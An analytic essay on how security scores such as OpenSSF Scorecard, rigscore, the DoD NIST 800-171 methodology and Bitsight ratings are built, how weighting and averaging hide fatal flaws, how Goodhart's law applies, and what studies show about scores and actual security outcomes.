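# Security scores as targets: what the number measures and what it is taken to certify

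## What a security score is and what it is taken to show

A security score is a published number that summarises many tests of a piece of software, a website, a supplier or an organisation. Buyers use these scores to compare products they cannot inspect for themselves, and those being scored use them to decide what to fix. Many are hygiene scores, which record routine good practice and configuration, such as whether a second person reviews each code change. Nobody has to attempt a break-in to produce them.

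Scorecard is a free tool of this kind, made by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry body hosted by the Linux Foundation. It rates open-source projects from what it can read in their repositories, the online stores that hold a project's code and its history. One of its tests looks for a security policy, a page that tells outsiders how to report a flaw without making it public. Under the rules of May 2024, the tool searches a few usual folders for a file named SECURITY.md. A project earns six points out of ten if the file contains a correctly formed email or web address, and three more if it contains some text beyond the address. It earns the last point if the text has two matches among word fragments such as "vuln" and "disclos" and numbers that suggest a deadline, such as 30 or 90 days.

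Under those rules, a file can get full marks with a mail address and the sentence "We disclose every vulnerability within 90 days". The tool never sends mail to the address, so a project whose maintainers answer each report within a day gets the same ten as one whose mailbox nobody has opened for years. A project that handles reports well but explains its procedure only on its own website gets no points. The property people care about is that somebody receives reports and acts on them, and the file is a proxy, a measurable substitute for that property. OpenSSF uses a proxy because it scans a million projects every week, and a scanner can detect a file far more easily than it can determine how a team treats people who report vulnerabilities.

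### The parts of a score

A check is one test, such as the search for SECURITY.md. Scorecard scores each check from 0 to 10. A check's weight is the share of the total it can contribute. OpenSSF sets weights by risk, so a check it rates critical counts four times as much as one it rates low. The aggregate score is the single number Scorecard produces by combining the weighted results.

A grade is a coarser label, such as a letter or a medal, derived from a number or a list of requirements. OpenSSF also runs a badge scheme with passing, silver and gold levels, which Scorecard converts into numbers, giving 5 for passing, 7 for silver and 10 for gold.

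A gate is a rule that allows or blocks something at a set score. A company might set its build system to refuse any outside library that scores below 7. A library at 6.9 would then need another tenth of a point before the company could use it, but raising its score from 7 to 9 would make no further difference to that company's decision. OpenSSF suggests that users with a specific requirement check for it directly instead of relying on the aggregate score. For example, a user who wants to avoid abandoned code can check whether the owner has archived the repository.

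The people who produce, publish and rely on the score have different interests. OpenSSF's contributors choose the checks and the weights, and OpenSSF openly calls every step of this "opinionated". It also publishes the weekly results as a public dataset. Maintainers can put a badge with their current score on the project's front page, so the scored party may also be the one advertising the result. Those who rely on the score are mostly developers deciding whether to build on someone else's code. OpenSSF means to serve them and the maintainers with the same tool, but a maintainer needs to know which check failed and why, while a developer with several hundred dependencies would like one number for each.

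### Three claims that one number may carry

A reader might take a project's score of 8 out of 10 to mean that a certain set of checks gave certain results. A stronger reading is that projects with higher scores suffer fewer security incidents than projects with lower ones. A still stronger reading is that this project is secure. Each reading needs its own evidence, because evidence for a weaker one is not enough to support a stronger one.

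Supporting the claim about check results requires a record of the tool's version, the date of the run, and the checks the tool could apply. Only a person with administrator access can see certain settings that protect a project's main line of code. For anyone else, Scorecard computes the result as if the project met those requirements, so two people can scan the same project on the same day and correctly get different results. The check on signed releases finds signature files but does not verify the signatures, so a pass supports only the claim that signature files accompany the releases. OpenSSF acknowledges that its checks produce false positives and false negatives. To learn how many, someone would have to examine a sample of projects by hand and count the tool's mistakes.

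Testing the claim about incidents requires data on outcomes. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described the usual procedure for mental tests, which also applies directly to security scores: give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and compute the correlation. The study tests prediction if the outcome comes later than the test; otherwise it shows only that the two are correlated at that time. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Scorecard in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* They drew on scores for 767,389 packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 191,158 in PyPI, its Python counterpart, and built five statistical models relating scores to the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported.

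Much then depends on the outcome measure. A count of reported vulnerabilities includes only the flaws that someone has looked for and reported, not all the flaws in the code, and it does not measure incidents. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same problem in psychology, where the outcome researchers use to judge a test may be "no more valid than the test". Even if projects with higher scores have fewer incidents, raising a score may not make a project safer, because a well-funded team may pass more checks and have fewer incidents without one causing the other. A correlation would be enough for a buyer choosing between two libraries, but a maintainer deciding how to spend the next month needs evidence that a change in practice changes the outcome.

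Figures about groups of systems cannot settle whether a particular system is secure. If 10 per cent of low-scoring projects and 5 per cent of high-scoring projects suffered an incident in a year, it would be useful to know that high scorers had fewer incidents, but one in twenty of them would still suffer one. Judging a particular system would require evidence about that system, such as who might attack it and with what means, how its users have deployed it, and what a skilled tester achieved when trying to get in. Even then, the conclusion would hold only for the attackers and conditions that someone had considered.

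### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Psychologists have debated this kind of problem for decades under the name of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading of a score. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them, and rejects the common habit of calling a test itself valid. One test can therefore support one reading well and another badly. Messick applied the principle to scores for objects and institutions as well as people, so it also covers software.

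Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how claiming that a test measures an attribute takes more evidence than reporting a correlation. Suppose a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the researcher reports only the correlation, there is nothing to interpret and little to dispute. But if the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition instead. The researcher then needs further results. For example, test scores should agree with friends' ratings of tenseness, and they should not correlate with social class or career aims, as would be expected if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called this process construct validation. A construct is an attribute that has to be inferred because no single observation defines it. Security is a construct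 in this sense, because no agreed measurement settles how secure a system is. A correlation between a security score and one kind of incident can therefore be only part of the evidence that the score measures security.

A proxy can still become trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It proved so much more consistent than touch that it replaced touch as the standard. Its use was also supported by melting points that came out nearly the same each time and, eventually, by a physical theory that explained why mercury expands. A hygiene score would need comparable support before anyone could trust it over a direct test of the system.

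Messick named two ways a reading can fail, and Scorecard's checks illustrate both. A measure may leave out part of the construct. OpenSSF strongly urges maintainers to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, but no check covers it because GitHub and GitLab, which host the code, do not make public whether an account uses it. A measure may also pick up things unrelated to the construct, which can raise or lower the score. Scorecard gives full marks for contributors only to projects with active contributors from at least three companies, so a careful programmer working alone cannot get full marks on that check. Word fragments in a policy file can raise the score, because they earn a point whether or not anyone follows the policy.

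### Goodhart's law

Evidence for a reading of a score can also go out of date because people have started to act on the score. The best-known statement of this comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had previously kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975, many of the relations between measures of money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

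Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked on the pattern that year at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. A statistical regularity, he said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It accepts that the oil shock and the surge in inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but notes that the chosen targets fared worst. It also makes a point that later retellings tend to omit. People adjust their behaviour to meet a target, but the authority that set it wants a success to report and may ignore manipulation it notices. A company that has promised its board a rising security score faces the same temptation.

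Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably has priority. He argued that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores meaningless and took up teaching time. Campbell still thought that such tests could be good indicators where teachers aimed at general competence and did not teach to the test.

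The wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a study of audit in British universities, and drew on a similar line by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. Her example was examinations. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. Reference works such as FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* have since adopted her sentence.

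Strathern's short version is easier to remember, but it omits two parts of Goodhart's that matter for security scores. Goodhart described a tendency, while Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions. Goodhart also referred to a regularity, meaning a relation between two quantities that people had actually observed. For a security score, that would be the relation between scores and incidents. If nobody has shown that this relation exists, its collapse can't explain why the score fails to predict incidents. The claim about check results can remain true under any amount of pressure, because a check that reports a SECURITY.md file is correct even if someone wrote the file only for the points.

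### Gaming and misreading

A score can mislead because of what the scored party does or what the reader concludes from it. Gaming a score means raising it without a matching improvement in the property it is meant to measure. A maintainer who pastes in a template policy, collects the ten points and never opens the mailbox has gamed the check. Motive alone does not determine whether a change counts as gaming. If another maintainer adds the same file only for the points but then starts answering the reports that arrive, the property has improved along with the score. This is roughly the effect OpenSSF hopes the tool will have.

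A score can be misread even when the scored party does nothing to cause it. A buyer who concludes from an honestly earned 9 that the software has no exploitable holes is inferring that the system is secure from check results alone, without evidence for that inference. The publisher can make this mistake more likely. OpenSSF presents Scorecard as a way to help judge whether dependencies "are safe". Further down the same page, it warns that the aggregate score doesn't show which individual practices a project follows, but readers who see only the badge see neither statement.

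Gaming a score and misreading it call for different fixes. The score's producer can make a check harder to pass without doing the work, for example by sending a test report to the address in the policy file and timing the reply. That would do little to help a buyer who mistook a 9 for proof of security, and who might trust the score even more after hearing that it had become harder to cheat.

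## How checks and weights become one number, and what the number hides

Most security scores are weighted averages. A tool gives each check a result, multiplies it by the check's weight, adds up the products and divides by the total weight. Anyone with the published weights can repeat the calculation. Averaging also limits how far one serious failure can lower the score, even when nobody has tried to game it.

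### One score worked through

headlessmode's *rigscore* is an open-source tool with rules short enough to work through by hand. It rates the configuration of AI coding environments, in which an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude reads a developer's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. The tool is small and has no official standing, but headlessmode, the website that presents it, lists its weights and deductions. Version 2.0.0, which the project's page described in June 2026, has 13 scored checks whose weights add up to 100. Seven more carry no weight.

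Several checks concern things specific to this kind of environment. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a program that connects an assistant to something outside it, such as a database or files on a disk. CLAUDE.md is a file of rules a developer writes for the assistant, and a skill file holds reusable instructions for a particular task. The last column of the table gives the marks from a sample report on the same page.

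| Check | What it looks at | Weight | Sample result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server configuration | What the assistant's tool servers can reach | 14 | 0 |
| Cross-config coherence | Whether written rules match actual settings | 14 | 14 |
| Skill file safety | Malicious or risky content in skill files | 10 | 10 |
| CLAUDE.md governance | Written rules for the assistant | 10 | 10 |
| Claude settings safety | Settings that bypass permission requests | 8 | 8 |
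| Deep source secrets | Passwords and keys in source code | 8 | N/A |
| Secret exposure | Passwords and keys in configuration files | 8 | 8 |
| Credential storage hygiene | Where credentials are kept | 6 | 6 |
| Docker security | Settings of software containers | 6 | 6 |
| Infrastructure security | Safeguards around the development process | 6 | 5 |
| Unicode steganography | Hidden characters in instruction files | 4 | 4 |
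| Permissions hygiene | Who can read or change sensitive files | 4 | 4 |
| Git hooks | Scripts that run when a developer saves or sends code | 2 | 2 |

Each check starts at 100 per cent. A critical finding reduces it to zero, each warning takes off 15 percentage points, and each informational note takes off 2, though notes alone cannot push a check below 50. The tool then multiplies the percentage by the check's weight. A single warning would explain the 5 out of 6 for infrastructure security, since 85 per cent of 6 is 5.1.

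These rules determine how much each kind of problem counts relative to the others, and some of the results are odd. Twenty-five notes lower a check's score to 50, while three warnings lower it only to 55. If all 13 checks apply, a critical finding about git hooks takes 2 points off the total, while a warning about an MCP server takes off 2.1.

The weights partly reflect a view of risk. Early versions weighted all checks roughly equally, until headlessmode's *rigscore v0.3.0* argued that an exposed server with access to files is a fundamentally different risk from a missing hook. headlessmode's *rigscore v0.4.0* also favours the AI-specific checks because other tools do not have them. This has no bearing on how much damage a failed check could cause, though it may be a good reason to install rigscore. headlessmode has since cut the server check from 18 points to 14. According to headlessmode's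 *rigscore v1.0.0*, users can also select profiles with different weights for different kinds of project, so a total means little without the version and profile that produced it.

A total of 90 or more gets an A, 75 to 89 a B, 60 to 74 a C, 40 to 59 a D and anything lower an F. headlessmode describes a B as "Good foundation, some gaps" and an F as "Critical issues, fix immediately".

### A critical finding and a B

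The project in the sample report has a critical issue because one of its MCP servers can reach the top of the filesystem, and so the whole disk. The server check therefore scores 0 out of 14. The other checks add up to 77 points. The deep search for secrets runs only on request and returned N/A, so under the published rules the tool spreads its weight over the other checks. This is the same as dividing 77 by the 92 points still available, which gives a score of about 84 out of 100.

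The page prints 78. The other two adjustments in the rules don't explain the gap, because one lowers the score for contradictions, which this project doesn't have, and the other applies only when most of the weight is missing. An older sample on headlessmode's *rigscore* page, for version 0.7.2, has a similar problem. It showed 74, a C, which is the plain sum of the points, but dividing by the 92 points available would have given 80, a B. Perhaps nobody recalculated the samples when the rules changed. Readers can find these discrepancies only because the formula is published.

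Scores of 78 and 84 both earn a B and would pass the tool's default gate of 70. The sample report lists the critical finding directly under the grade, so a developer who runs the tool by hand will see it, but someone who receives only the total will not.

Even a rule against contradictions has a limited effect on the score. Suppose CLAUDE.md had told the assistant never to leave the project's folder, and the tool rated the conflict with the server's settings as critical. The coherence check would also drop to zero, and the tool would take another 10 points off the total. The project would end at 58, a D, although the server could read the same files as before. In a project where all 13 checks apply and everything else is perfect, the exposed server alone would leave a score of 86, a B, and adding the contradiction would lower it to 62, a C.

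This happens because an average lets points from one check replace points lost on another. In the sample, the marks for container settings, file permissions and hidden characters add up to 14, the same number lost on the server check, yet none of the three restricts what the server can read. Such offsetting is defensible when defences are layered, so that an attacker who gets past one must still get past the next. But if a system has several separate ways in, an attacker can choose the weakest, and strong defences on the others do little to protect the system.

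### Checks that find nothing

Now suppose the server's configuration is in a location the tool does not scan. The server still has access to the whole disk, but the check returns N/A and the tool leaves its 14 points out of the calculation. The same project scores 77 out of 78, about 99, and gets an A. It would have received the same rounded score, with 91 out of 92, if the developer had fixed the problem by limiting the server to the project's folder.

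Dropping a check is fair when it has nothing to examine, so projects that use no containers should not lose marks over container settings. But N/A can mean either that a risk is absent or that the tool failed to find it. If every N/A counted as zero, the project would score 77 whether or not the tool found the server, so nobody could gain by hiding a bad result. However, every project would lose marks for each technology it did not use.

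headlessmode's partial remedy depends on coverage, the share of the checks that the tool could apply, which it measures by weight. If the applicable checks carry fewer than 50 points, the tool multiplies the score by their share of the total weight. This creates a cliff. A project that passes everything scores 100 with 50 points of coverage and 48 with 48 points, so the presence of a git-hooks check worth 2 points can separate an A from a D. The sample project is nowhere near the cliff: after the server check drops out, it still has 78 points of coverage and loses nothing.

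rigscore's own code falls on the wrong side of it. Ten of 19 checks found nothing to examine, and the tool gave itself 35, an F. headlessmode calls this intended, on the principle that "Partial coverage means partial confidence", and sets the gate for its own builds at 30. The principle is sound, but a project with full coverage and a great many faults could also score 35. Printing the score on the applicable checks next to the coverage would keep those two cases apart.

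### Minimums, caps and vetoes

Other ways of combining the same results give a fatal weakness more influence. Under a minimum rule, the headline score is the score of the weakest check. A cap limits the total whenever there is a serious finding, and a veto blocks approval without changing the total. The table applies each rule to the sample project, using an illustrative cap of 59 (the top of the D band) and a veto on any critical finding.

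| Rule | Server has the whole disk | Server limited to the project | Server not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 84, B | 99, A | 99, A |
| Minimum | 0, F | 83, B | 83, B |
| Cap at 59 | 59, D | 99, A | 99, A |
| Veto | 84, blocked | 99, allowed | 99, allowed |

The minimum rule scores the exposed server most harshly and is the least useful for tracking progress. A team could fix every other problem in the project and still see a zero, and one mistaken finding could produce the same zero in a project with no problems. The rule is more practical when it compares a few broad areas. *Rigor3*, a small tool that rates code, architecture and engineering practice, gives each area 20 controls worth 5 points apiece and reports the lowest area score as its headline score. Points still add up within an area, so one fatal failure would lower that area's score by only 5 points out of 100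 if Rigor3 did not also cap scores for serious findings.

A cap erases differences only between projects whose averages are above it. With a cap of 59, a project with one critical finding and an average of 84 gets the same score as one with three critical findings and an average of 62. The publisher also has to justify where it sets the cap and where it draws the line between a serious finding and an ordinary one.

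A veto is a separate rule that can fail a project whatever its total, so the total can still record gradual progress. tittle-xyz's *toaster-ready*, which rates how ready a code repository is for newcomers to work in, fails a build if the score is below a threshold, 50 by default. It also fails the build, whatever the score, if the repository lacks an essential such as a README file or has a password written into the code. A veto catches only the faults on its list, so a project with a dangerous fault that nobody thought to include can still pass if its total is high enough. OpenSSF goes further in the Security Baseline for its own projects and asks for specific results instead of a total.

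None of these rules helps when the tool misses the server, as the last two columns of the table show, because each rule needs a finding to act on. To close that gap, a veto would have to treat "not found" as a failure for any check on its list, and projects without an MCP server would then need a way to prove they don't have one.

### Scorecard's average

Scorecard's total is also a weighted average, with a weight of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk checks, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. In 2022 there were 18 checks. The only critical one looked for dangerous workflows, which are automated build steps that an outsider could exploit to run malicious code. The weights added up to 105, so a project that failed this check and got full marks on the rest would have scored 9.0 out of 10. The four low-risk checks had the same total weight as the critical one.

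A check with a large weight can have little effect on how scores differ. In *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), a study of packages from npm and PyPI, Zahan and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent passed the dangerous-workflow check. Even an empty repository got 10 out of 10, since it had no workflow that could contain a dangerous pattern. A check that nearly every project passes adds nearly the same amount to every total, so it does little to tell projects apart. Multiplying a check's weight by the standard deviation of its results, a measure of how widely they vary, gives an estimate of its influence. For npm packages, the result is 5 for dangerous workflows and 11.5 for the low-risk check on whether a project has published a licence. By this estimate, the licence check spread out the scores more than twice as much as the dangerous-workflow check, the only one that OpenSSF considered critical.

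Scorecard gives a check 0 if it has established that a project does not follow the practice, and -1 if it could not reach a conclusion. The -1 is left out of the average, so it does not lower the project's score. Zahan and colleagues report that the check for signed releases, which has a weight of 7.5, was inconclusive for 97.5 per cent of npm packages and 93.0 per cent of PyPI packages. Three of the 18 checks were missing from the weekly public scan because they needed too many requests to GitHub. A project with 8 out of 10 on each of the other checks in that scan would score 8.0 if the result for signed releases was inconclusive, and 7.4 if the tool had determined that the releases were unsigned.

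### The defence department's subtraction

The US Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) applies to contractors that hold the department's sensitive but unclassified information. A contractor starts with a perfect score of 110, which is also the number of security requirements it must meet. It loses 5 points for an unmet requirement if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of this information, 3 if the effect would be confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect.

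The methodology lists 42 requirements worth 5 points each, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1. For two others, on encryption and on logging in with more than one proof of identity, a contractor loses 3 or 5 points depending on how much it has done. The last requirement, a written system security plan, has no point value. A contractor that had a plan and met nothing else would lose 313 points and score -203. *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the DoD's chief information officer, gives the same range and a minimum passing score of 88.

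A score on this scale is hard to interpret without knowing the deductions. The pass mark of 88 is 80 per cent of 110, but a contractor at 88 has lost only 22 of the 313 points it could have lost, or 7 per cent. A contractor with a score of zero has still avoided about 65 per cent of the possible deductions, so zero does not mean total failure.

Subtraction also allows strengths to offset a fatal weakness. According to the methodology, failure to restrict a system to authorised users "renders all the other Access Control requirements ineffective". The assessor deducts 5 points for this failure but can still mark the other access requirements as met, so a contractor with no other gaps scores 105.

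The contracting rules therefore let some gaps block a pass regardless of the total score. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, lists the conditions for a conditional pass, which a contractor can receive with some requirements unmet. The score must be at least 88, and no unmet requirement may be worth more than 1 point, with an exception for encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation. Some requirements must be met whatever their value. A contractor that scores 88 with 22 permitted one-point gaps can thus get a conditional pass, but one that scores 105 with a single five-point gap cannot.

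Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the federal rule as it stood in June 2026, a requirement that does not apply counts as met. But a contractor without an up-to-date security plan gets no score, because the assessor has no description of the systems to assess. The 2020 methodology also gives each score a confidence level. Confidence is low if the contractor assessed itself, medium if defence staff reviewed the security plan, and high if they verified that the safeguards were in place. rigscore includes doubt in the score by multiplication, whereas the department reports confidence separately, so a contractor's 95 stays a 95 and the buyer can see how thoroughly it was checked.

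### When the total and its parts disagree

Averaging can also hide that some components moved in the opposite direction from the total. In *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment*, Paul and Alsmadi (2026) combined the results of six scans of Linux servers into a score out of 100. Two broad configuration audits had a weight of 0.20 each. A narrower audit, a network vulnerability scan and two file-integrity tools had 0.15 each. File-integrity tools record a system's files and report any later change, since an intruder may have made an unexpected one.

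Paul and Alsmadi recorded the file-integrity baseline only once, before they hardened the servers by tightening their settings. Hardening changes files, so one file-integrity tool's score fell from 83.4 to 75.0 and the other's from 82.4 to 77.7, while the composite rose from 58.34 to 68.17. Paul and Alsmadi take the divergence as an argument for combining tools, because an administrator with only a file-integrity tool might think the system had become unstable. It is at least as good an argument for leaving these two components out of the composite. The administrator's own improvements lowered both scores, and recording a new baseline after each approved change would have prevented this.

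Switching on a firewall lifted the vulnerability component from 0 to 47, which supplied 7.05 of the 9.83 points the composite gained. The first stage of hardening also blocked password logins and remote logins to the main administrator account, and the composite rose from 58.34 to 64.80. If the vulnerability component had stayed at 0, the composite would have fallen to 57.75. Safer login settings might therefore have slightly lowered the score of a server whose firewall was already running. Paul and Alsmadi scanned each configuration only once, so a difference this small could be chance, but the direction follows from the formula.

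Paul and Alsmadi also tested a server running DVWA, a training web application with deliberate security holes, at its most vulnerable setting. It scored 70.55 before hardening and 73.20 afterwards, both higher than the 68.17 of the fully hardened server without the application. The scans examine the operating system and the network, and Paul and Alsmadi state that flaws in the application are outside their scope, so those flaws have zero weight in the composite score.

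The unit over which a score is averaged can introduce weights that nobody chose. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined results for TS-Guard, a classifier that judges each step an AI agent proposes to take and blocks those it considers unsafe. The test data contained 731 steps from 197 interactions. Classifiers are often scored by F1, which combines precision, here the share of blocked steps that were unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe steps that were blocked. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. It does not count the safe steps that the classifier let through.

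TS-Guard's F1 was .902 when every step counted equally. It fell to .719 when Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction the same weight, although the classifier's decisions were the same. The 72 harmful interactions averaged 7.29 steps and the 125 harmless ones 1.65, so harmful interactions made up 37 per cent of the interactions but supplied 72 per cent of the steps. The published accuracy figures imply that TS-Guard blocked about 97 per cent of the unsafe steps and about 46 per cent of the safe ones. Because there were relatively few safe steps, these false alarms lowered the F1 by step only slightly.

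Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and safe cases, rose from .754 to .776 under the same reweighting, so the fall in F1 does not mean that the classifier is worse than it first appeared. A rule that blocked everything would have an F1 of .836 by step and .535 by interaction, so TS-Guard's lead over that rule grows from .066 to .184. The right weighting depends on what a buyer needs to know. Demirkiran and Ernstberger advise evaluators to report results for the same unit that their deployment claim covers, so a vendor who promises to protect whole tasks should report results by task.

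## Whether higher scores go with better security

Two main studies have compared Scorecard's totals with data on security outcomes. The first, in 2022, found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, but a much larger one in 2025 found that they had fewer. The studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Neither gives a maintainer strong reason to expect that raising a score will prevent an attack.

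### More reported flaws at higher scores

In a 2022 study, Zahan and colleagues started from nearly a million scored packages but used only the 2,422 (1,833 from npm and 589 from PyPI) that had at least one vulnerability in either of two public databases, OSV and Snyk. They fitted a straight line to the aggregate scores and vulnerability counts, and the count rose by about 0.5 for each extra point of score. That is a fairly steep slope, since the typical package had about two reported vulnerabilities. But the score accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in the counts (R² = 0.04), so it was almost useless for predicting the count of any one package.

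Four other models used the individual checks instead of the total. Three explained between 9 and 12 per cent of the variation. The fourth, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did slightly worse than guessing the average count for every package. From these models the team identified active maintenance, code review, branch protection and a security policy as the most important practices, and concluded that adopting them would improve security. The importance ranking doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows how much each check contributed to a model's predictions, and a check can contribute because packages that pass it tend to have more vulnerabilities.

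The choice of packages also limits the result. Because every package in the sample had at least one reported flaw, the study could not test whether high scorers are more likely to have none. The packages were also unusually popular. On average, 427 other packages depended directly on each one, and users downloaded it 72 million times a year. More people look for flaws in popular code, and a popular project also tends to have enough contributors to review each other's changes. Popularity could raise both the score and the number of reported flaws.

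Zahan and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much a vulnerability count depends on searching. Researchers applied five detection techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, and identified 1,047 vulnerabilities. The public record listed 11 at the time. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a trust index for open-source dependencies, treats popularity and scrutiny as the explanation for the 2022 result. The 2022 team offered popularity only as a possible explanation and said that it had not controlled for it.

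Scorecard scores also reflected only roughly the last 90 days of a project's activity, while the vulnerability databases covered the package's whole life. A project that had many vulnerabilities years ago and then introduced code review would have a high score and many recorded vulnerabilities.

### Fewer open flaws at higher scores

In a doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, Zahan (2025) set out to correct several of these weaknesses. The new sample of 145,817 npm packages included those with no reported vulnerabilities. Zahan measured three outcomes: the number of known, unfixed vulnerabilities in a package and everything it depends on; the average time a package keeps using an outdated dependency; and the average time it keeps using a dependency that is both outdated and vulnerable, counted from the release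 of a fix. The third outcome was available for only 15 per cent of the packages because it requires a known vulnerability and a published fix.

Zahan used propensity score matching to compare similar projects. A model used each project's age, size, downloads, number of contributors, number of direct dependencies and time since the last change to estimate how likely the project was to have a high score. Zahan then paired each high scorer with a low scorer that had about the same estimate. The table gives the average differences between matched projects.

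| Outcome | High scorers compared with similar low scorers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known open vulnerabilities | 5.2 fewer | 4.7 to 5.7 |
| Time to replace a vulnerable dependency | 216.8 days shorter | 193.2 to 241.8 |
| Time to update any outdated dependency | 52.3 days shorter | 44.8 to 60.2 |

These results are compatible with those of 2022. The 2022 count included every flaw ever reported in the package's own code, fixed or not. The later count included only flaws still open, many of them presumably in the package's dependencies. A busy, well-run project can have a long history of reported flaws and none open today.

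There are some large exceptions to the averages. Among small projects, high scorers took 146 days longer than low scorers to update their dependencies, and among projects with little recent activity the difference was 212 days.

A project needed a score of only 3 out of 10 to count as a high scorer in the study, and the average was 2.4. The study therefore mostly compares neglected projects with slightly less neglected ones. It provides very little evidence about the difference between a 7 and a 9, the range where a company would be likely to set a gate.

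An earlier version of the analysis, which covered 146,951 packages, had the opposite result for repair times. After matching, high scorers took 74.7 days longer to replace a vulnerable dependency, against an average of about 1,085 days for all packages with data. The later version raised the cutoff for a high score from the median to the top quarter, added time since the last change to the matched characteristics, and changed the method of averaging. Any of these changes might have reversed the result. The confidence intervals in the table account for chance differences between samples of projects but not for such choices, so the repair result is much less certain than its interval suggests.

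Matching can't balance unrecorded factors, such as whether an employer pays for security work. Zahan acknowledges this and also notes that the data, which come from a single point in time, can't show whether practices changed before outcomes did.

### How much of the result is arithmetic

A more specific problem with the finding about open vulnerabilities is that the outcome also appears to be part of the score it is compared with. Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check gives 10 to a project with no known open vulnerabilities, 9 to a project with one, and 0 to a project with more than nine. Zahan obtained the outcome by converting this score back into a count, and reran the check for the raw number wherever the score was 0. For that reason, the dissertation leaves the check out of its models of individual practices. But it uses the aggregate score as Scorecard calculates it, and OpenSSF's sample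 output lists Vulnerabilities among the checks that go into the total.

The overlap is large enough that a change in the outcome alone could move a project from the low group to the high group. Under the 2022 weights, the check has 7.5 of the 105 points of weight. But many npm projects have no automated workflows, pull requests or releases on GitHub, so six checks drop out of their average, leaving a total weight of 67.5. Going from more than nine open vulnerabilities to none would then raise such a project's score by 10 × 7.5 / 67.5, or 1.1 points, if nothing else about it changed. The median score was 2.0 and the cutoff for a high score was 3, so that increase would take such a project from the median to above the cutoff.

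Scores on the Vulnerabilities check also vary a great deal between projects. Its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, the estimate of influence used earlier for licences and workflows, is 34. The figure for the check on automatic dependency updates is 29, and those for all other checks that applied to nearly every project are much lower.

Part of the 5.2 therefore comes from including the Vulnerabilities check in the score. Measuring how much would require recalculating every total without that check and matching the projects again, which is feasible because the dataset is public. The other two outcomes have the same problem to a lesser degree. A project that is slow to replace vulnerable dependencies will tend to have more of them on the day of the scan, which lowers its score.

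Zahan also reports that many projects in OpenSSF's public dataset had a perfect 10 for Vulnerabilities, but that running the tool directly on some of them turned up vulnerabilities. The public dataset is skewed towards popular projects, so any counts taken from it would have made those projects look better than they were.

The size of the effect per point of score needs care too. The regression models describe the logarithm of the expected count:

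log(expected vulnerabilities) = a + b × score + terms for the other characteristics

Adding one point to the score therefore multiplies the expected count by e^b. The earlier version of the analysis reported a b of -1.4 and interpreted it as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point. But a b of -1.4 means a fall of about 75 per cent, since e^-1.4 is about 0.25. A project with 16 expected vulnerabilities would have 4 at one point higher and 1 at two points higher, which is hard to believe. The -1.4 came from a model with a separate component for packages that have no vulnerabilities, and this kind of model failed to produce a stable answer in the revised analysis. The simpler model in the dissertation gives -0.20, a fall of 18 per cent per point, which would reduce 16 vulnerabilities to about 13. The dissertation treats such coefficients as percentages, which is a fair approximation when they are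 this small.

### Company ratings and insurance claims

Ratings of whole companies have been tested better in one respect, because the ratings came before the outcomes. Bitsight sells security ratings based on what it can observe from outside a company's network, such as how quickly the company patches known flaws and whether its machines show signs of infection. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, from October 2022, took the ratings of 12,000 of the insurance broker's clients at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 and counted the incidents during that year. The data covered almost 16,000 company-years, with an incident rate of 2.35 per cent, which works out at roughly 375 incidents.

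| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Risk of an incident relative to the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

In these figures, risk hardly differs between the top two bands, so a company that raised its score from 710 to 760 would move into a band with nearly the same risk. Most of the difference is between companies scoring above and below about 650.

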